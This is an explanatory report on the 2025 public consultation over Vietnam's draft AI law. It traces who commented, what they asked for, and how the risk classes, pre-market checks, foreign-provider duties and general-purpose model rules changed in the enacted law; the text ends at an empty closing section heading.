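# The 2025 public consultation on Vietnam's draft Law on Artificial Intelligence

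## How the ministry ran the consultation

The Ministry of Science and Technology drafted Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, the country's first statute devoted to AI, and opened the draft for public comment from 29 September to 20 October 2025. Firms, lawyers, business chambers and academics commented while officials were still rewriting the text. The National Assembly (Quốc hội) passed the law on 10 December 2025, effective 1 March 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law Foundation and Outlook* (2026). Article 1 of the enacted text, Quốc hội's *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), covers the research, development, supply, deployment and use of AI systems, but excludes activities that serve only defence, security or cryptography.

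### Background

In June 2025, before the drafting began, the Assembly passed the Law on Digital Technology Industry, which included some initial provisions on AI systems and was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. Baker McKenzie's earlier article, *Vietnam's draft AI law* (2025), reports that in late August the government told the ministry to write a separate AI law to replace those provisions. The ministry's draft had the same starting date, so it would have replaced the provisions on the day they took effect.

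The government argued that existing laws left gaps and that a single new statute could protect rights, keep the country secure and make it more competitive. The law was also meant to serve a goal set by the Communist Party's Politburo in Resolution 57, which was to place Vietnam among the region's leading countries in AI. On 15 September the ministry announced that the law and an updated national AI strategy would be ready by the end of the year, according to Tilleke & Gibbins (2025), another law firm. The regulatory news service MLex reported in *Vietnam draft AI law outlines risk-based obligations for AI providers* that the draft appeared only a month after the ministry had announced that it was writing one.

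A bill like this one starts in a ministry, which writes the text and collects comments. A specialist committee of the National Assembly examines it, in this case the Committee on Science, Technology and Environment. The minister then presents it to the Standing Committee, the small body that directs the Assembly's work, and later to the full Assembly, whose deputies debate it, ask for changes and vote. The ministry's comment period was therefore the first of several opportunities to ask for different wording.

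### The September draft

The draft of 29 September sorted AI systems into four levels of risk. It banned systems of unacceptable risk, such as those that manipulate people, and put strict duties on high-risk systems in fields like health, finance, education and justice. It called for transparency and labels for medium-risk systems and left low-risk systems to voluntary standards. Baker McKenzie traces the four levels to the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, along with the rules for general-purpose models and the division of duties between those who supply a system and those who deploy it. The national fund for AI development, the tax breaks for AI clusters, and the principles stressing national sovereignty and cultural preservation were not modelled on the EU act. The government would set up a national AI commission and the fund, and issue guidance, by 1 July 2026. The bans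 and the sandbox (a scheme for trying out products under supervision with some rules relaxed) would apply from 1 January 2027, and the high-risk duties would apply in full from 1 July 2027. High-risk systems already in use would get another 24 months.

Much of the argument over the draft was about which duties developers, providers and deployers should have. A developer researches and develops an AI system or model. A provider puts it on the market or into use under its own name, and a deployer uses it in professional work or to deliver a service. One company can be all three. A high-risk system is one that can cause significant harm to life, health, rights or important public interests. In a conformity assessment, the provider or an outside body checks that such a system meets the law's requirements. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, and other firms build their own systems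 on top of it.

### The timetable

On 26 September, three days before the draft came out, Deputy Minister Bùi Hoàng Phương outlined the bill when he opened AI4VN, an annual conference that the newspaper VnExpress organises under the ministry's auspices. He described five core principles, risk-based management and clear labels, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam moves towards comprehensive legal framework for AI* (2025). Baker McKenzie counted seven principles in the draft. The deputy minister also said the ministry was trying out AI in its own work, including drafting legal documents, but did not connect this to the AI bill.

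Digital Policy Alert's *Vietnam*, an entry in a database that tracks technology regulation, lists the consultation as running from 29 September to 20 October, a period of 21 days. MLex's *Vietnam releases draft AI law for public comment* (2025) pointed out that the closing date was also the first day of the Assembly's tenth session, where the bill was already due for discussion. The ministry still had about four weeks between the last comment and the start of the legislature's work, because the minister did not take the bill to the Standing Committee until 17 November.

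Officials revised the draft while comments were still coming in. They produced one revision on 6 October and another on 10 October, and the version numbers in the file names rose from 2.0 to 5.0 over those four days. Some of the changes were substantive. Article 1 in the 6 October revision of *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025) ("Draft Law on Artificial Intelligence") refers to state management of AI in Vietnam. The 10 October version adds activities that affect users or organisations in Vietnam, which could change whether the law applied to a foreign company.

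Fast revision can put a better version of the text in front of the next audience, but it also makes it harder for commenters to translate the text, circulate it among members or clients and agree on a position. BSA's *Vietnam* (2025), which the software trade association filed on the last day, urged the ministry to allow more time for consulting industry and to leave an adequate gap between the publication of the implementing rules and their entry into force.

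The parliamentary stage was also quick. Minister Nguyễn Mạnh Hùng presented the bill to the Standing Committee on 17 November (The Hanoi Times, *Vietnam moves to ban harmful AI systems over safety risks*) and to the Assembly on 21 November (VietNamNet, *AI law draft sets out strict penalties and fake content warnings*). Deputies discussed it in groups that morning and strongly supported it, according to VietnamPlus' *Bill lays legal groundwork for responsible AI development*. Digital Policy Alert dates the bill's introduction to 27 November, but the VietNamNet and VietnamPlus reports are more reliable on this because they describe the day's proceedings. Another draft was out by 25 November, and MLex's *Vietnam removes data localization requirements in new draft AI law* (2025) described its changes to the duties of foreign providers. The Assembly voted on 10 December, 72 days after the ministry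 first published its text.

### The workshops of 15 and 17 October

The best-documented event of the consultation took place in Hanoi on the afternoon of 15 October. The hosts were the Assembly's Committee on Science, Technology and Environment, the ministry, and the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry (VCCI), which gathers business comments on draft laws and publishes them on its website VIBonline. The audience included experts, scholars, lawyers, journalists and company representatives, according to VietnamPlus. The participants discussed the 10 October draft.

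Trần Văn Khải, the committee's deputy chairman, opened the meeting by calling the law urgent and asking for a balance between control and encouragement. Đậu Anh Tuấn, VCCI's deputy secretary-general and head of its legal department, gave its general message. According to VCCI (2025), Tuấn praised the draft for reaching many international standards in a short time, citing risk-based management, the sandbox and the labelling of AI-generated content. Tuấn also had reservations, saying the law should stay flexible, keep paperwork light for small firms and startups, and make clear who, from developer to deployer, bears legal responsibility. Tuấn wanted serious investment in data and computing power as well. VCCI accepted "objective legal responsibility" for high-risk systems, provided the law also settled insurance, limits on liability and how parties share the risk. The phrase, from VCCI's English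 text, seems to mean liability without proof of fault.

VCCI accepted the bill's basic design and did not ask the ministry to drop or postpone it. In *Vietnam's AI law*, Song (2025) reported for the business newspaper VnEconomy that VCCI worried rigid rules would stifle creativity in a fast-changing field, and that it therefore thought the state needed ways to test and update them. Domestic business representatives at the workshop disputed how heavy and how exact the duties should be.

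The published reports make it hard to tell how many people in the room shared any particular request. VCCI's account attributes four requests to "many opinions": clear boundaries of intellectual property among developers, suppliers and deployers, specific guidance on labels, a more flexible check before launch, and rules on citing the sources from which AI learns. Trần Văn Trí's *Góp ý Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), the slides that the director of the legal-information company LuatVietnam brought to the workshop, makes the same four points in very similar wording. The VnEconomy article credits "delegates" with proposals for chatbot guidelines, visiting experts and templates in the style of AI Verify, Singapore's framework for testing AI systems, but all of these appear in the paper from a single company, FPT Software. Other participants may well have agreed, but treating the press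 reports as evidence of demand separate from the submissions means counting some of the same people twice.

The committee and the ministry held a second workshop on the morning of 17 October at the offices of the National Assembly's agencies, this time with the Vietnam Union of Science and Technology Associations. The discussion was more academic. Hồ Tú Bảo, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Studies in Mathematics, objected that the draft's national strategy favoured generative AI, which produces new content, and neglected analytical AI, which finds patterns in existing data and makes predictions. The professor also asked the drafters to revisit several definitions and add one of AI ethics. Other delegates thought that the draft's list of things protected by intellectual property law was bound to leave something out. Deputy Minister Phạm Đức Long answered that the ministry would consider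 as many of the proposals as possible, according to VJST's *Strengthening legal framework, promoting sustainable development of AI* (2025), an account in the ministry's own journal.

The committee took part in both meetings. Khải told the second workshop that the committee would analyse the opinions and written comments for its own examination of the bill, and would work with the ministry on the text. A request made on 15 or 17 October could therefore reach the law through either the ministry's drafters or the legislators who reviewed their draft, so anyone tracing a change to its origin needs to consider both.

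### Who commented

Trần Vũ Hà Minh, chief adviser on responsible AI at FPT Software, part of one of Vietnam's largest technology groups, FPT, spoke at the first workshop and wrote the company's paper, *Ý kiến đóng góp về dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025) (roughly, "Comments on the draft Law on Artificial Intelligence"). The paper cites an estimate from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, that about 47,000 Vietnamese firms took up AI in 2024, bringing the total to nearly 170,000, or 18% of all firms. Minh argues that most of them are beginners, who tend to start with a chatbot, so the state should publish simple instructions for deploying one properly. The paper also makes more technical requests about risk classes and developers' duties.

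The law firm Lexcomm Vietnam made the most closely argued submission from the first workshop. Its *Ý kiến đóng góp về dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), dated 13 October, went to the committee, the ministry and the drafting board. The firm goes through the 10 October text article by article, asks what vague terms mean, and repeatedly holds up the EU AI Act as the model. It explicitly states its concern for multinational providers, which may offer thousands of models and systems worldwide.

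LuatVietnam took part in the workshop with a commercial interest in the draft law, because it runs AI Luật, an assistant that answers questions about Vietnamese law. Trần Văn Trí's slides describe uncertainty about who is responsible for the assistant's output, which risk class it falls into, and what it must label. The last slide offers the audience free accounts. The digital economy institute at the University of Transport Technology also commented on the draft.

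EuroCham, the European business chamber in Vietnam, sent three members of its digital committee to the first workshop. They asked for more regulation in some areas. According to EuroCham (2025), the chamber thought one of the draft's exemptions was too broad, and it wanted specific protection for children and duties for users. BSA, the Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies internationally, concentrated on issues affecting firms that sell across borders, including the storage of data inside Vietnam.

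AmCham Hanoi, the American chamber of commerce there, and the US-ASEAN Business Council do not appear to have published comments on the 2025 draft. Both signed a joint letter with BSA in May 2026 (Sitkoff, Ragland and colleagues), but it was about the later decree that implements the law. The published accounts of the two workshops do not mention any Japanese or Korean chamber of commerce or any United Nations body.

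Some scholarly comment was published too late to influence the law. *Một số góp ý hoàn thiện dự thảo Luật* (Nguyễn Bích Thảo, Nguyễn, 2026) compares the draft with legislation elsewhere and recommends improvements. Its abstract describes the Assembly's debate as still to come, but the journal's website gives the publication date as 23 February 2026, more than two months after the vote.

### Answers to comments, and a warning about article numbers

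Vietnamese ministries answer comments on a bill in a table that lists each commenter, the comment, and the ministry's response, which either accepts the comment or explains why not. The same ministry's table for an earlier plan to amend the Law on Science and Technology gives an idea of how much these tables reveal. *Bản tổng hợp, giải trình, tiếp thu, ý kiến góp ý* (Bộ Khoa học và Công nghệ, 2023) follows the 2015 law on making legal documents, which Vietnam has since replaced. The ministry wrote to 96 bodies, nearly all of them ministries, government agencies and provincial authorities. Seventy replied, and 23 of those agreed with everything.

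Many of the responses consist only of the word for "accepted", and some cells are blank. "Accepted" may not mean full agreement. When the Ministry of Finance questioned whether a science fund should continue to exist, its comment was marked as accepted, with an explanation that the fund was still necessary, with some changes to its rules. So even a complete table for the AI law would need careful reading. Without one, a match between a request and a later draft doesn't show that the request led to the change. Other commenters, other ministries or the deputies may have wanted the same thing, or the drafters may have decided on it independently.

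It is safer to compare a submission with a later text by the content of a rule than by its article number, because the numbering differs between drafts. Lexcomm Vietnam found the labelling rule in Article 10(3) of the September draft and in Article 12 of the October one. FPT Software's paper cites the 10 October text in a footnote, but it puts the duty of providers to classify their own systems in Article 13 and the list of high-risk systems in Article 14. Lexcomm Vietnam, commenting on what should be the same document, has them in Articles 11 and 15. A marked-up copy of the 6 October revision, also titled *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), has high-risk systems at Article 14, so FPT Software was probably working from that file. The two versions are easy to confuse because commenters call the 10 October text "Draft 2", while the file with "2.0" in its name is the one from 6 October.

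| Text | Date | Other names | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| September draft | 29 September 2025 | "Draft 1" | On the ministry's website at the opening of the consultation |
| 6 October revision | 6 October 2025 | Version 2.0 | On VIBonline |
| October draft | 10 October 2025 | Version 5.0, "Draft 2" | On VIBonline, for the 15 October workshop |
| November draft | Reported 25 November 2025 | None in common use | After the Assembly's discussion of 21 November |
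| Enacted law | 10 December 2025 | Law No. 134/2025/QH15 | In force from 1 March 2026 |

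## Scope, risk classes and checks before sale

The October draft required companies to complete a procedure before selling a high-risk AI system in Vietnam. Suppose a software firm in Hanoi builds a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants, and sells it under its own brand to a bank. The firm is both developer and provider, and the bank, which uses the tool to hire staff, is the deployer.

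### The procedure in the October draft

Article 1 of the October draft exempted training, research, development and testing that stayed entirely inside an organisation. The exemption applied only if the work did not affect users, third parties or the outside environment, and the organisation was not yet offering a product or service on the market. The firm could build its tool and test it on invented applications without having to comply with the law. If it let the bank try the tool on real applicants, the trial would affect third parties and the exemption would end.

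Another exemption covered AI for defence, security, intelligence and cryptography, and a further one covered AI for scientific research. If a system had both an exempt purpose and a civilian one, its civilian functions stayed subject to the law "when put on the market". That phrase was added four days after the 6 October revision, and it loosened the rule for projects still in development.

The next step was to find the system's risk class. Article 10 defined four:

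- Unacceptable risk: the system could do serious and irreparable harm to human rights, national security or public order, or served acts that the law prohibits.
- High risk: it could do significant harm to people, organisations or important public interests.
- Medium risk: it could deceive, confuse or manipulate users who did not realise that they were dealing with AI or with something AI had made.
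- Low risk: everything else.

A ranking tool can keep someone from getting a job, so the firm would probably have called it high-risk. But the firm could also have argued that the bank's recruiters made the real decision. Article 10 did not define how much harm was "significant", and Article 9 left the detailed criteria to the government.

Article 11 of the draft required the provider or importer to classify an AI system before sale or deployment, keep a technical file and take legal responsibility for the classification. A provider unsure of the class could send its file to the ministry, as the standing body of the planned national AI commission, and ask for written confirmation. The confirmation would have legal force, and the provider could challenge it by complaint or in court.

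Article 15 required a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, which could take two forms. Either a designated or recognised body examined the system and issued a certificate, or the provider assessed its own system and signed a declaration of conformity. The draft called the second form "supervision during use", which was confusing because Article 18 required every high-risk system to pass its assessment before sale. The prime minister would issue a list showing which form each system needed. Until then, a provider could not have known whether it needed an outside certificate or could assess its system itself.

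The assessment tested the system against the duties in Article 16. For the ranking tool, the firm had to check that the training data represented job applicants, reduce bias, keep logs, protect the tool from attack and give recruiters a way to intervene. The firm also had to register the tool in a national database before sale. Article 23, which set out the registration rules, made basic information about high-risk systems public and encouraged but did not require registration of medium- and low-risk systems.

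A "significant change" after launch required a new assessment. If the firm began selling the tool for promotion decisions, it would have had to repeat the process because the tool's purpose had changed. Automatic updates did not count as significant changes if the firm had foreseen and assessed them in its original file.

### Research before launch

The exemption for internal research drew opposing comments. EuroCham thought leaving out projects not yet on the market could create a legal gap, and suggested widening the law's scope. The digital economy institute at the University of Transport Technology wanted a clear line between research and commercial use, so that the law would not hinder innovation.

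EuroCham's published summary describes the exemption for internal work as extending to projects that involve third parties, but the draft exempted such work only if it did not affect them. The separate exemption for scientific research left a larger gap because it covered systems and models "developed or used" for research, without any condition about effects on other people. A hospital testing an experimental diagnostic model on patients in a study might have relied on it. The institute's concern was also reasonable, since a university group may build many experimental systems and never offer any to the public.

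Article 1 of the enacted law does not exempt research, and no other article exempts it as a whole. But classification and conformity assessment are required before a system goes into use, so researchers avoid most of the procedure if their systems stay in the laboratory.

Decree 142, which implements much of the law and took effect on 1 May 2026, eases some requirements. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), it exempts some research and testing from transparency duties, and certain internal-use systems may fall outside the medium and high risk classes. According to Nam Dương's *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*, in the newspaper Lao Động, classification under Article 6 of the decree applies only to AI systems. A model needs no class of its own unless it is a component of a specific system.

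Other rules do apply during research and development. Article 7 of the enacted law forbids developing AI for banned purposes and using research or testing as a cover for breaking the law. Article 12 makes developers responsible for safety and for dealing with incidents. The law therefore includes EuroCham's wider scope but only part of the institute's clear line. It does not define "putting into use", so it is hard to tell whether the firm's trial at the bank would count.

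### Objections to the checks

FPT Software expected self-classification to make compliance considerably more work, especially for companies that supply or localise many systems. It pointed out that providers would have to decide which systems were high-risk before the government had issued its criteria, and that different companies might reach different answers. It also complained that the draft placed no limit or control on bringing AI systems into Vietnam. Here it was asking for more regulation, although most of the proposals in its paper would have made compliance easier.

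The company asked the drafters to specify what a technical file must contain and how to keep it. It also asked them to confirm that "self-assessment" allowed a provider to hire an outside laboratory, in Vietnam or abroad, which would help small firms that lack the necessary staff. For systems that might be high-risk, it proposed that the provider notify the authorities and submit a summary of its technical file, rather than wait for a licence. Inspectors could still trace the system later, and the procedure would not block imports or new products.

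Lexcomm Vietnam, concerned for multinational providers, wanted to limit self-classification and conformity assessment to systems that were on the prime minister's list or likely to be added to it. This is somewhat circular, because a provider has to examine a system to find out whether it is likely to be listed. Lexcomm also asked for a list like Annex III of the EU AI Act, which names fields and the specific uses within each that count as high-risk. This request was probably more useful, because a precise list can make the examination short. Annex III includes tools that filter job applications, so a similar list would have given the Hanoi firm its answer at once.

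Lexcomm also noticed that Articles 11 and 24 of the draft used "importer" without defining it. A company that resells foreign software could not tell whether it had to classify every product it sold.

The law firm Lexcomm's request on human oversight has weaker support. It wanted the duty to apply only to decisions with legal effects or a significant adverse effect on health, safety or basic rights, and cited Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. But that article uses such a threshold for a person's right to an explanation. The EU's human oversight requirement is in Article 14, which applies to high-risk systems generally. Lexcomm's proposal would have made Vietnam's oversight rule lighter than the EU's.

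LuatVietnam's Trần asked for a more flexible check under Article 18 so that it would not slow product launches in a fast-changing field. The slides do not estimate the delay or distinguish certification from self-assessment. Certification would make a company wait for an outside body, while self-assessment would let it work at its own pace, so the strength of the objection depended on how many systems the prime minister required to be certified.

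### The requests and the enacted law

The enacted law has three risk classes, because it moves the banned uses to a separate article on prohibited acts. The table compares the requests with the law's text and includes later rules where they affect the comparison.

| Request | Made by | Enacted law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover projects before market launch | EuroCham | Article 1 has no research exemption | Met |
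| Clear line between research and commercial use | University of Transport Technology institute | Articles 10 and 13 apply before a system is "put into use", an undefined term | Partly met |
| Clearer definition and method for high-risk systems | EuroCham | Article 9 keeps the broad test of harm and adds criteria such as field of use and number of people affected | Partly met |
| Limit self-classification and assessment to systems likely to be listed | Lexcomm Vietnam | Article 10 makes every provider classify, but only medium- and high-risk systems need a classification file | Partly met |
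| High-risk list modelled on Annex III | Lexcomm Vietnam | Article 13 leaves the list to the prime minister, who issued it in 2026 | Partly met |
| Early date for the list | FPT Software | Article 13 sets no date | Not met |
| Definition of "importer" | Lexcomm Vietnam | The term no longer appears | Met by deletion |
| Definition of the technical file | FPT Software | Article 14 limits the file to what assessment and inspection need, without defining it | Partly met |
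| Right to use an outside assessor | FPT Software | Article 13 allows it for conformity assessment; Article 10 does not mention it for classification | Partly met |
| Light notification in place of licensing | FPT Software | Article 10 requires notification, but Article 13 keeps certification for some systems | Partly met |
| More flexible checks before launch | Trần | Article 13 keeps the checks; Article 21 lets sandbox results count towards them | Partly met |
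| Duties for developers | FPT Software | Article 14 has no list of duties for them | Not met |
| Duties for users | EuroCham | Article 14 requires users to follow instructions and report incidents | Met |
| Threshold for human oversight | Lexcomm Vietnam | Article 14 has none | Not met |

Some of these matches may be coincidental. The October draft had at least 56 articles and the enacted law has 35, so the drafters may have removed "importer" only to shorten the text. They also removed the definition of "significant change", although Article 13 still requires a new assessment after such a change, so the law is less clear than the draft on this point.

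The new notification rule is close to FPT Software's proposal but goes further. The October draft required registration only for high-risk systems. Under Article 10 of the enacted law, providers of medium-risk systems must also notify the ministry of their classification before use. The procedure is simple. According to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, providers file their own declaration on a national portal, which automatically issues an identification code. The firm reported on 5 June 2026, more than a month after the decree took effect, that the portal had not opened and the government had announced no other formal way to file.

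The decree also specifies some of the paperwork FPT Software wanted to know about. The classification file covers the system's purpose, setting, affected users, main input data and measures against risk. Providers generally do not have to hand over source code, model parameters or raw training data. The ministry will offer an optional electronic tool to help with classification, according to Index.vn's *classification of ai system risk levels into high medium and low*.

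The change most relevant to LuatVietnam's complaint concerns the sandbox. The October draft let companies gather data in sandbox trials, but the trials could not replace a certificate. Article 21 of the enacted law lets the authorities consider trial results when deciding whether to recognise a conformity assessment or to waive, reduce or adjust other duties. Article 25 provides for help with assessment costs for startups and small firms, along with free templates and self-assessment tools. A company with a high-risk product must still finish its assessment before launch.

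### Who has to do what

Article 16 of the October draft gave providers and deployers one shared list of duties, so they would have had to work out who checked the training data and who kept the technical file. Article 14 of the enacted law gives each its own list. The provider manages risk, maintains data quality as far as technically possible, keeps the technical file and the logs, and designs the system so that people can intervene. The deployer runs the system within its stated purpose, keeps data secure and makes sure someone can intervene during use. The deployer may rely on the provider's classification, but if it alters the system in a way that creates new or greater risk, it must work with the provider to reclassify it.

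Developers have no matching list of duties. FPT Software had argued that providers and deployers need the developer's cooperation to carry out most of the high-risk duties, from risk management to accuracy and security. The law does require developers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, but the October draft already contained a similar duty. The omission would not affect the Hanoi firm if it wrote the whole tool itself. But if it had bought the ranking model from another company, Article 14 would not oblige that company to supply test results or details of its training data, so the firm would have to secure them by contract.

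Contracts also affect who finally pays for harm. Under Article 29, when a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone has followed the rules, the deployer compensates the injured person. It can then recover the money from the provider or developer if they have agreed to this. The deployer is not liable if the damage was entirely the victim's deliberate fault, or arose from force majeure or an emergency. The law does not fully meet VCCI's conditions for accepting such liability. It only encourages insurance, and Article 29 sets no ceiling on compensation. It also leaves the parties to settle much of the risk-sharing, so a small deployer with little bargaining power could bear the whole loss.

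### The list of 46 high-risk systems

The prime minister's list, Decision 33, came out on 30 June 2026, four months after the law took effect, and entered into force on 15 August. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) counts 46 systems:

| Sector | Systems | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | 31 | Autonomous driving, traffic signals, air traffic management |
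| Ethnic and religious affairs | 7 | Ranking applications for policy benefits |
| Education | 3 | Automatic grading and ranking of learners |
| Healthcare | 2 | Surgical robots |
| Banking | 2 | Automatic decisions on credit |
| Judicial proceedings | 1 | Large-scale biometric identification in public civil cases |

Article 9 of the law calls a system high-risk if it can do significant harm, but Article 6 of Decree 142, as Nam Dương reports it, defines high-risk systems as those on the list in Decision 33. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) confirms that only listed systems carry the heavier duties. For each entry, Decision 33 also states whether the provider needs an outside certificate or may assess the system itself. Together, these rules answer the two questions that the October draft left open for the Hanoi firm, and they come close to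 Lexcomm's wish to spare unlisted systems the full procedure.

Many entries on the list of high-risk systems apply only when no person meaningfully reviews the system's output. A credit-scoring system, for example, is listed if it grants loans without a credit officer's independent approval. Short summaries that omit this condition can make the list look broader than it is. The government portal's account, *Gov't promulgates list of high-risk artificial intelligence systems* (VGP, 2026), mentions systems "used to assist surgery", while Rahmat Lim & Partners describe machinery that carries out treatment without medical staff confirming each relevant change of settings.

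Under Decision 33, whether a system is classed as high-risk often depends on the absence of human review. Lexcomm's proposed threshold would instead have limited the oversight duty for systems already in that class. Companies will still have to judge what counts as meaningful review, a high-value transaction or an "uncontrolled" source of educational data. These questions are narrower than whether harm is "significant", but a provider that answers them too leniently could avoid the high-risk duties altogether.

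LuatVietnam's legal assistant, which answers questions about legislation, is fairly clearly not high-risk, because the only judicial entry on the list concerns biometric identification. It may be medium-risk if users might not realise that it is AI. The recruitment tool is not on the list either, because employment is not among the six sectors. Selling it to a bank does not change this, since the banking entries concern transactions and credit. If the tool only ranks applications for recruiters who know that it is AI, it is probably low-risk, and the firm would have to explain it to the authorities only if they saw signs of a violation or of harm to someone's rights or interests. The EU AI Act includes the same use in Annex III, its list of high-risk uses.

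So the list gives commenters much of the certainty they sought, partly by leaving out uses that the October draft's broad definition could have covered. The list is also awkward to combine with the decree's rules on later review, which, according to Tilleke & Gibbins, require providers to reclassify a system when a serious incident reveals a higher risk. If the recruitment tool was found to reject qualified applicants because of their sex or home province, the firm might have to review its classification, but under Article 6 the tool could not become high-risk until the prime minister added it to the list.

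## Foreign providers, data storage and general-purpose models

The October draft also applied to companies with no office in Vietnam. Its Article 2 covered foreign organisations whose activities affected people, organisations or systems in Vietnam. A Singapore company that sold Vietnamese banks software over the internet to approve or refuse loans automatically would therefore have come under the law. Article 2 of the 6 October revision of *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* was already about as broad, covering foreign work that affected Vietnamese users or the Vietnamese market, wherever the work took place.

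Article 2 of the enacted law looks narrower, because it covers foreign organisations that take part in AI activities "in Vietnam" and does not mention effects. A company that sells AI to Vietnamese banks probably still counts as supplying it in Vietnam. But a foreign developer whose model reaches the country only inside someone else's product now has a better argument that the law does not apply to it.

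### A presence in Vietnam

Under Article 16(3) of the October draft, a foreign provider with a high-risk system had to set up a legal entity in Vietnam or appoint an agent there. The entity or agent would handle notification, registration and testing, and would answer for violations. Article 19(3) let foreign companies with medium-risk systems choose between a legal representative and a contact point, but it attached legal responsibility to the role, which might have made it hard to find someone to accept it. Low-risk systems required neither a representative nor a contact point.

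Regulators have reason to want such rules because they cannot easily inspect or fine a company with no staff or property in the country. The cost falls hardest on foreign companies with few Vietnamese customers, which may decide that the market is not worth serving.

The enacted law keeps a lighter version of the local-presence requirement. Article 14(6) requires every foreign provider of a high-risk system to have a lawful contact point in Vietnam. Only those whose systems need an outside certificate must also have a commercial presence or an authorised representative. The law does not require a local presence for medium-risk systems. The Singapore company would therefore need at least a contact point. It would also need a commercial presence or a representative if the prime minister's list requires outside certification for its software.

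### Where companies must keep data

In its submission of 20 October, BSA asked the ministry to "eliminate data localization requirements", which make companies store or process data inside the country. The 10 October text of *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* had no express rule of this kind. The closest provision, Article 29 on sovereignty and security, required anyone who collected, stored, shared or transferred data for AI to follow Vietnam's laws on data, personal data, cybersecurity and intellectual property, with protection "not lower than the provisions of Vietnamese law". Article 25 made respect for data sovereignty a principle of building the national AI infrastructure.

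A company could have met these requirements from a server in Singapore, unless another Vietnamese law made it store the data locally. This was unsettled in October 2025 because the government was also preparing a new cybersecurity law. *Vietnam advised to ease up data localization requirements in new cybersecurity law* (Dinh, 2025) reports that BSA wanted that law to avoid storage mandates and restrictions on cross-border transfers, which it thought would weaken data security and hinder innovation. Any storage rule in the cybersecurity law would also have applied to AI companies through Article 29.

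BSA's published summary does not cite an article, so BSA may have meant this indirect effect or an express duty in another version. An express duty probably did exist at some point, because MLex reported on 25 November that foreign providers of high-risk systems would "no longer be required to store data in Vietnam". The earlier requirement was most likely in the bill that the minister had just presented to the Assembly, since the new draft replaced that bill.

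The law that the National Assembly passed has no storage clause either, but Article 7(3) still forbids using data for AI in breach of the laws on data and cybersecurity. Article 16(5) adds a requirement, absent from the October draft, that important AI applications in essential fields run on the national AI infrastructure for reasons of safety, security and control. The prime minister issues the list of these applications. The infrastructure includes facilities funded by private companies, but the law does not specify whether a data centre abroad could be part of it. If it could not, the rule would be stricter for the listed applications than a storage duty, because it would restrict where the software runs as well as where the data is stored.

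The debate over data has since moved to a proposed data security law. BSA (2026) commented in June 2026 on the policy proposals, which would sort data into groups with different levels of protection and separate business data from security data. Some data could then "circulate flexibly", with checks afterwards. A draft law was available by August, and BSA complained that the comment period was too short to compare it with existing legislation.

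### General-purpose models in the October draft

Articles 20 to 22 of the October draft dealt with general-purpose models. Article 20 gave anyone who developed or supplied one five duties:

- assess the model's risks, set limits on its use, and publish basic information about its abilities, known risks and safeguards;
- keep a technical file and protect security and data;
- give companies that use the model the documents and tools they need to comply with the law;
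- monitor the model, fix incidents and keep it under human control;
- make its output technically recognisable as the work of AI.

Under the draft, developers of open-source models did not have to assess and publish the risks or supply documents to other companies, unless the model posed a systemic risk. The draft defined an open-source model as one whose licence lets others freely use, change and redistribute its core components, including the code, the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and the training data "if any". Many companies publish a model's parameters but not its training data, and it is unclear whether their models would have qualified.

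Article 21 made companies that built on a general-purpose model responsible for their own systems. They could reuse the developer's documents but had to verify them. They could not avoid liability by blaming the model. The open-source exemption also stopped applying if a company used a free model to offer a high-risk system under its own name. A startup that built a credit-scoring tool this way might have had to do the risk assessment that the model's developer could skip.

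Systemic risk meant risk from a model's high-impact abilities that could spread widely through the businesses using it or across borders. A model could be classed as posing systemic risk in three ways. It could have high-impact abilities and significantly affect many systems, sectors or users. It could exceed a threshold for size, computing power or range of use, which the government had yet to set. Or the national AI commission could designate it, using qualitative criteria. A provider whose model met either of the first two conditions had to notify the authorities before release, and could argue on technical grounds that the model posed no systemic risk. Article 22 did not expressly give the same right to a provider whose model the commission had designated.

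Providers had to put these models through standardised evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model fail or misbehave. They also had to manage risks continuously, report serious incidents and maintain strong cybersecurity. The authorities could order a provider to fix problems or suspend the model, and could ban the model from the Vietnamese market if the provider broke these rules or the model caused serious harm.

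The October draft phased in the bans and the duties for high-risk AI systems, but not the duties for general-purpose models. Developers of these models would have had to comply from 1 January 2026, about ten weeks after the consultation closed.

### What the commenters wanted

BSA's members include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, which sell or develop general-purpose models. In its submission, BSA asked the ministry to focus duties on high-risk systems and to separate the responsibilities of developers, deployers and, where appropriate, integrators, who build AI into larger products. It also asked for more time for consultation and for the transition, since companies can do little to comply until they see the detailed rules.

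Lexcomm Vietnam wanted the test for systemic risk to follow an accepted international approach, such as the definition in the EU AI Act. The draft already resembled the EU act, which also combines high-impact capabilities, a computing threshold and designation by a regulator. But the EU act gives a figure for the threshold, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). It also compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models, while the Vietnamese draft put more weight on how widely a model's effects spread. A multinational would have needed one assessment instead of two if Vietnam had copied the EU test. The firm also asked the government to consult experts and affected companies before finalising any guidance on models.

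Lexcomm asked for developers of general-purpose models to have the same transition periods as providers of high-risk systems, arguing that they needed about as long to prepare. The firm also objected to inspectors' powers under Article 45 to demand technical files, logs and training data. The article referred to the laws on state secrets, personal data and information security, but did not mention trade secrets. Lexcomm asked for protection of trade secrets and intellectual property, as in Article 78 of the EU act.

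FPT Software asked for a transition of perhaps 12 to 18 months for systems already in use when the government issued its classification criteria. For high-risk systems, this was less generous than the draft, which apparently gave existing ones until July 2029. The proposal would have helped more with medium-risk systems, for which the draft had no transition period.

### The November draft and the enacted law

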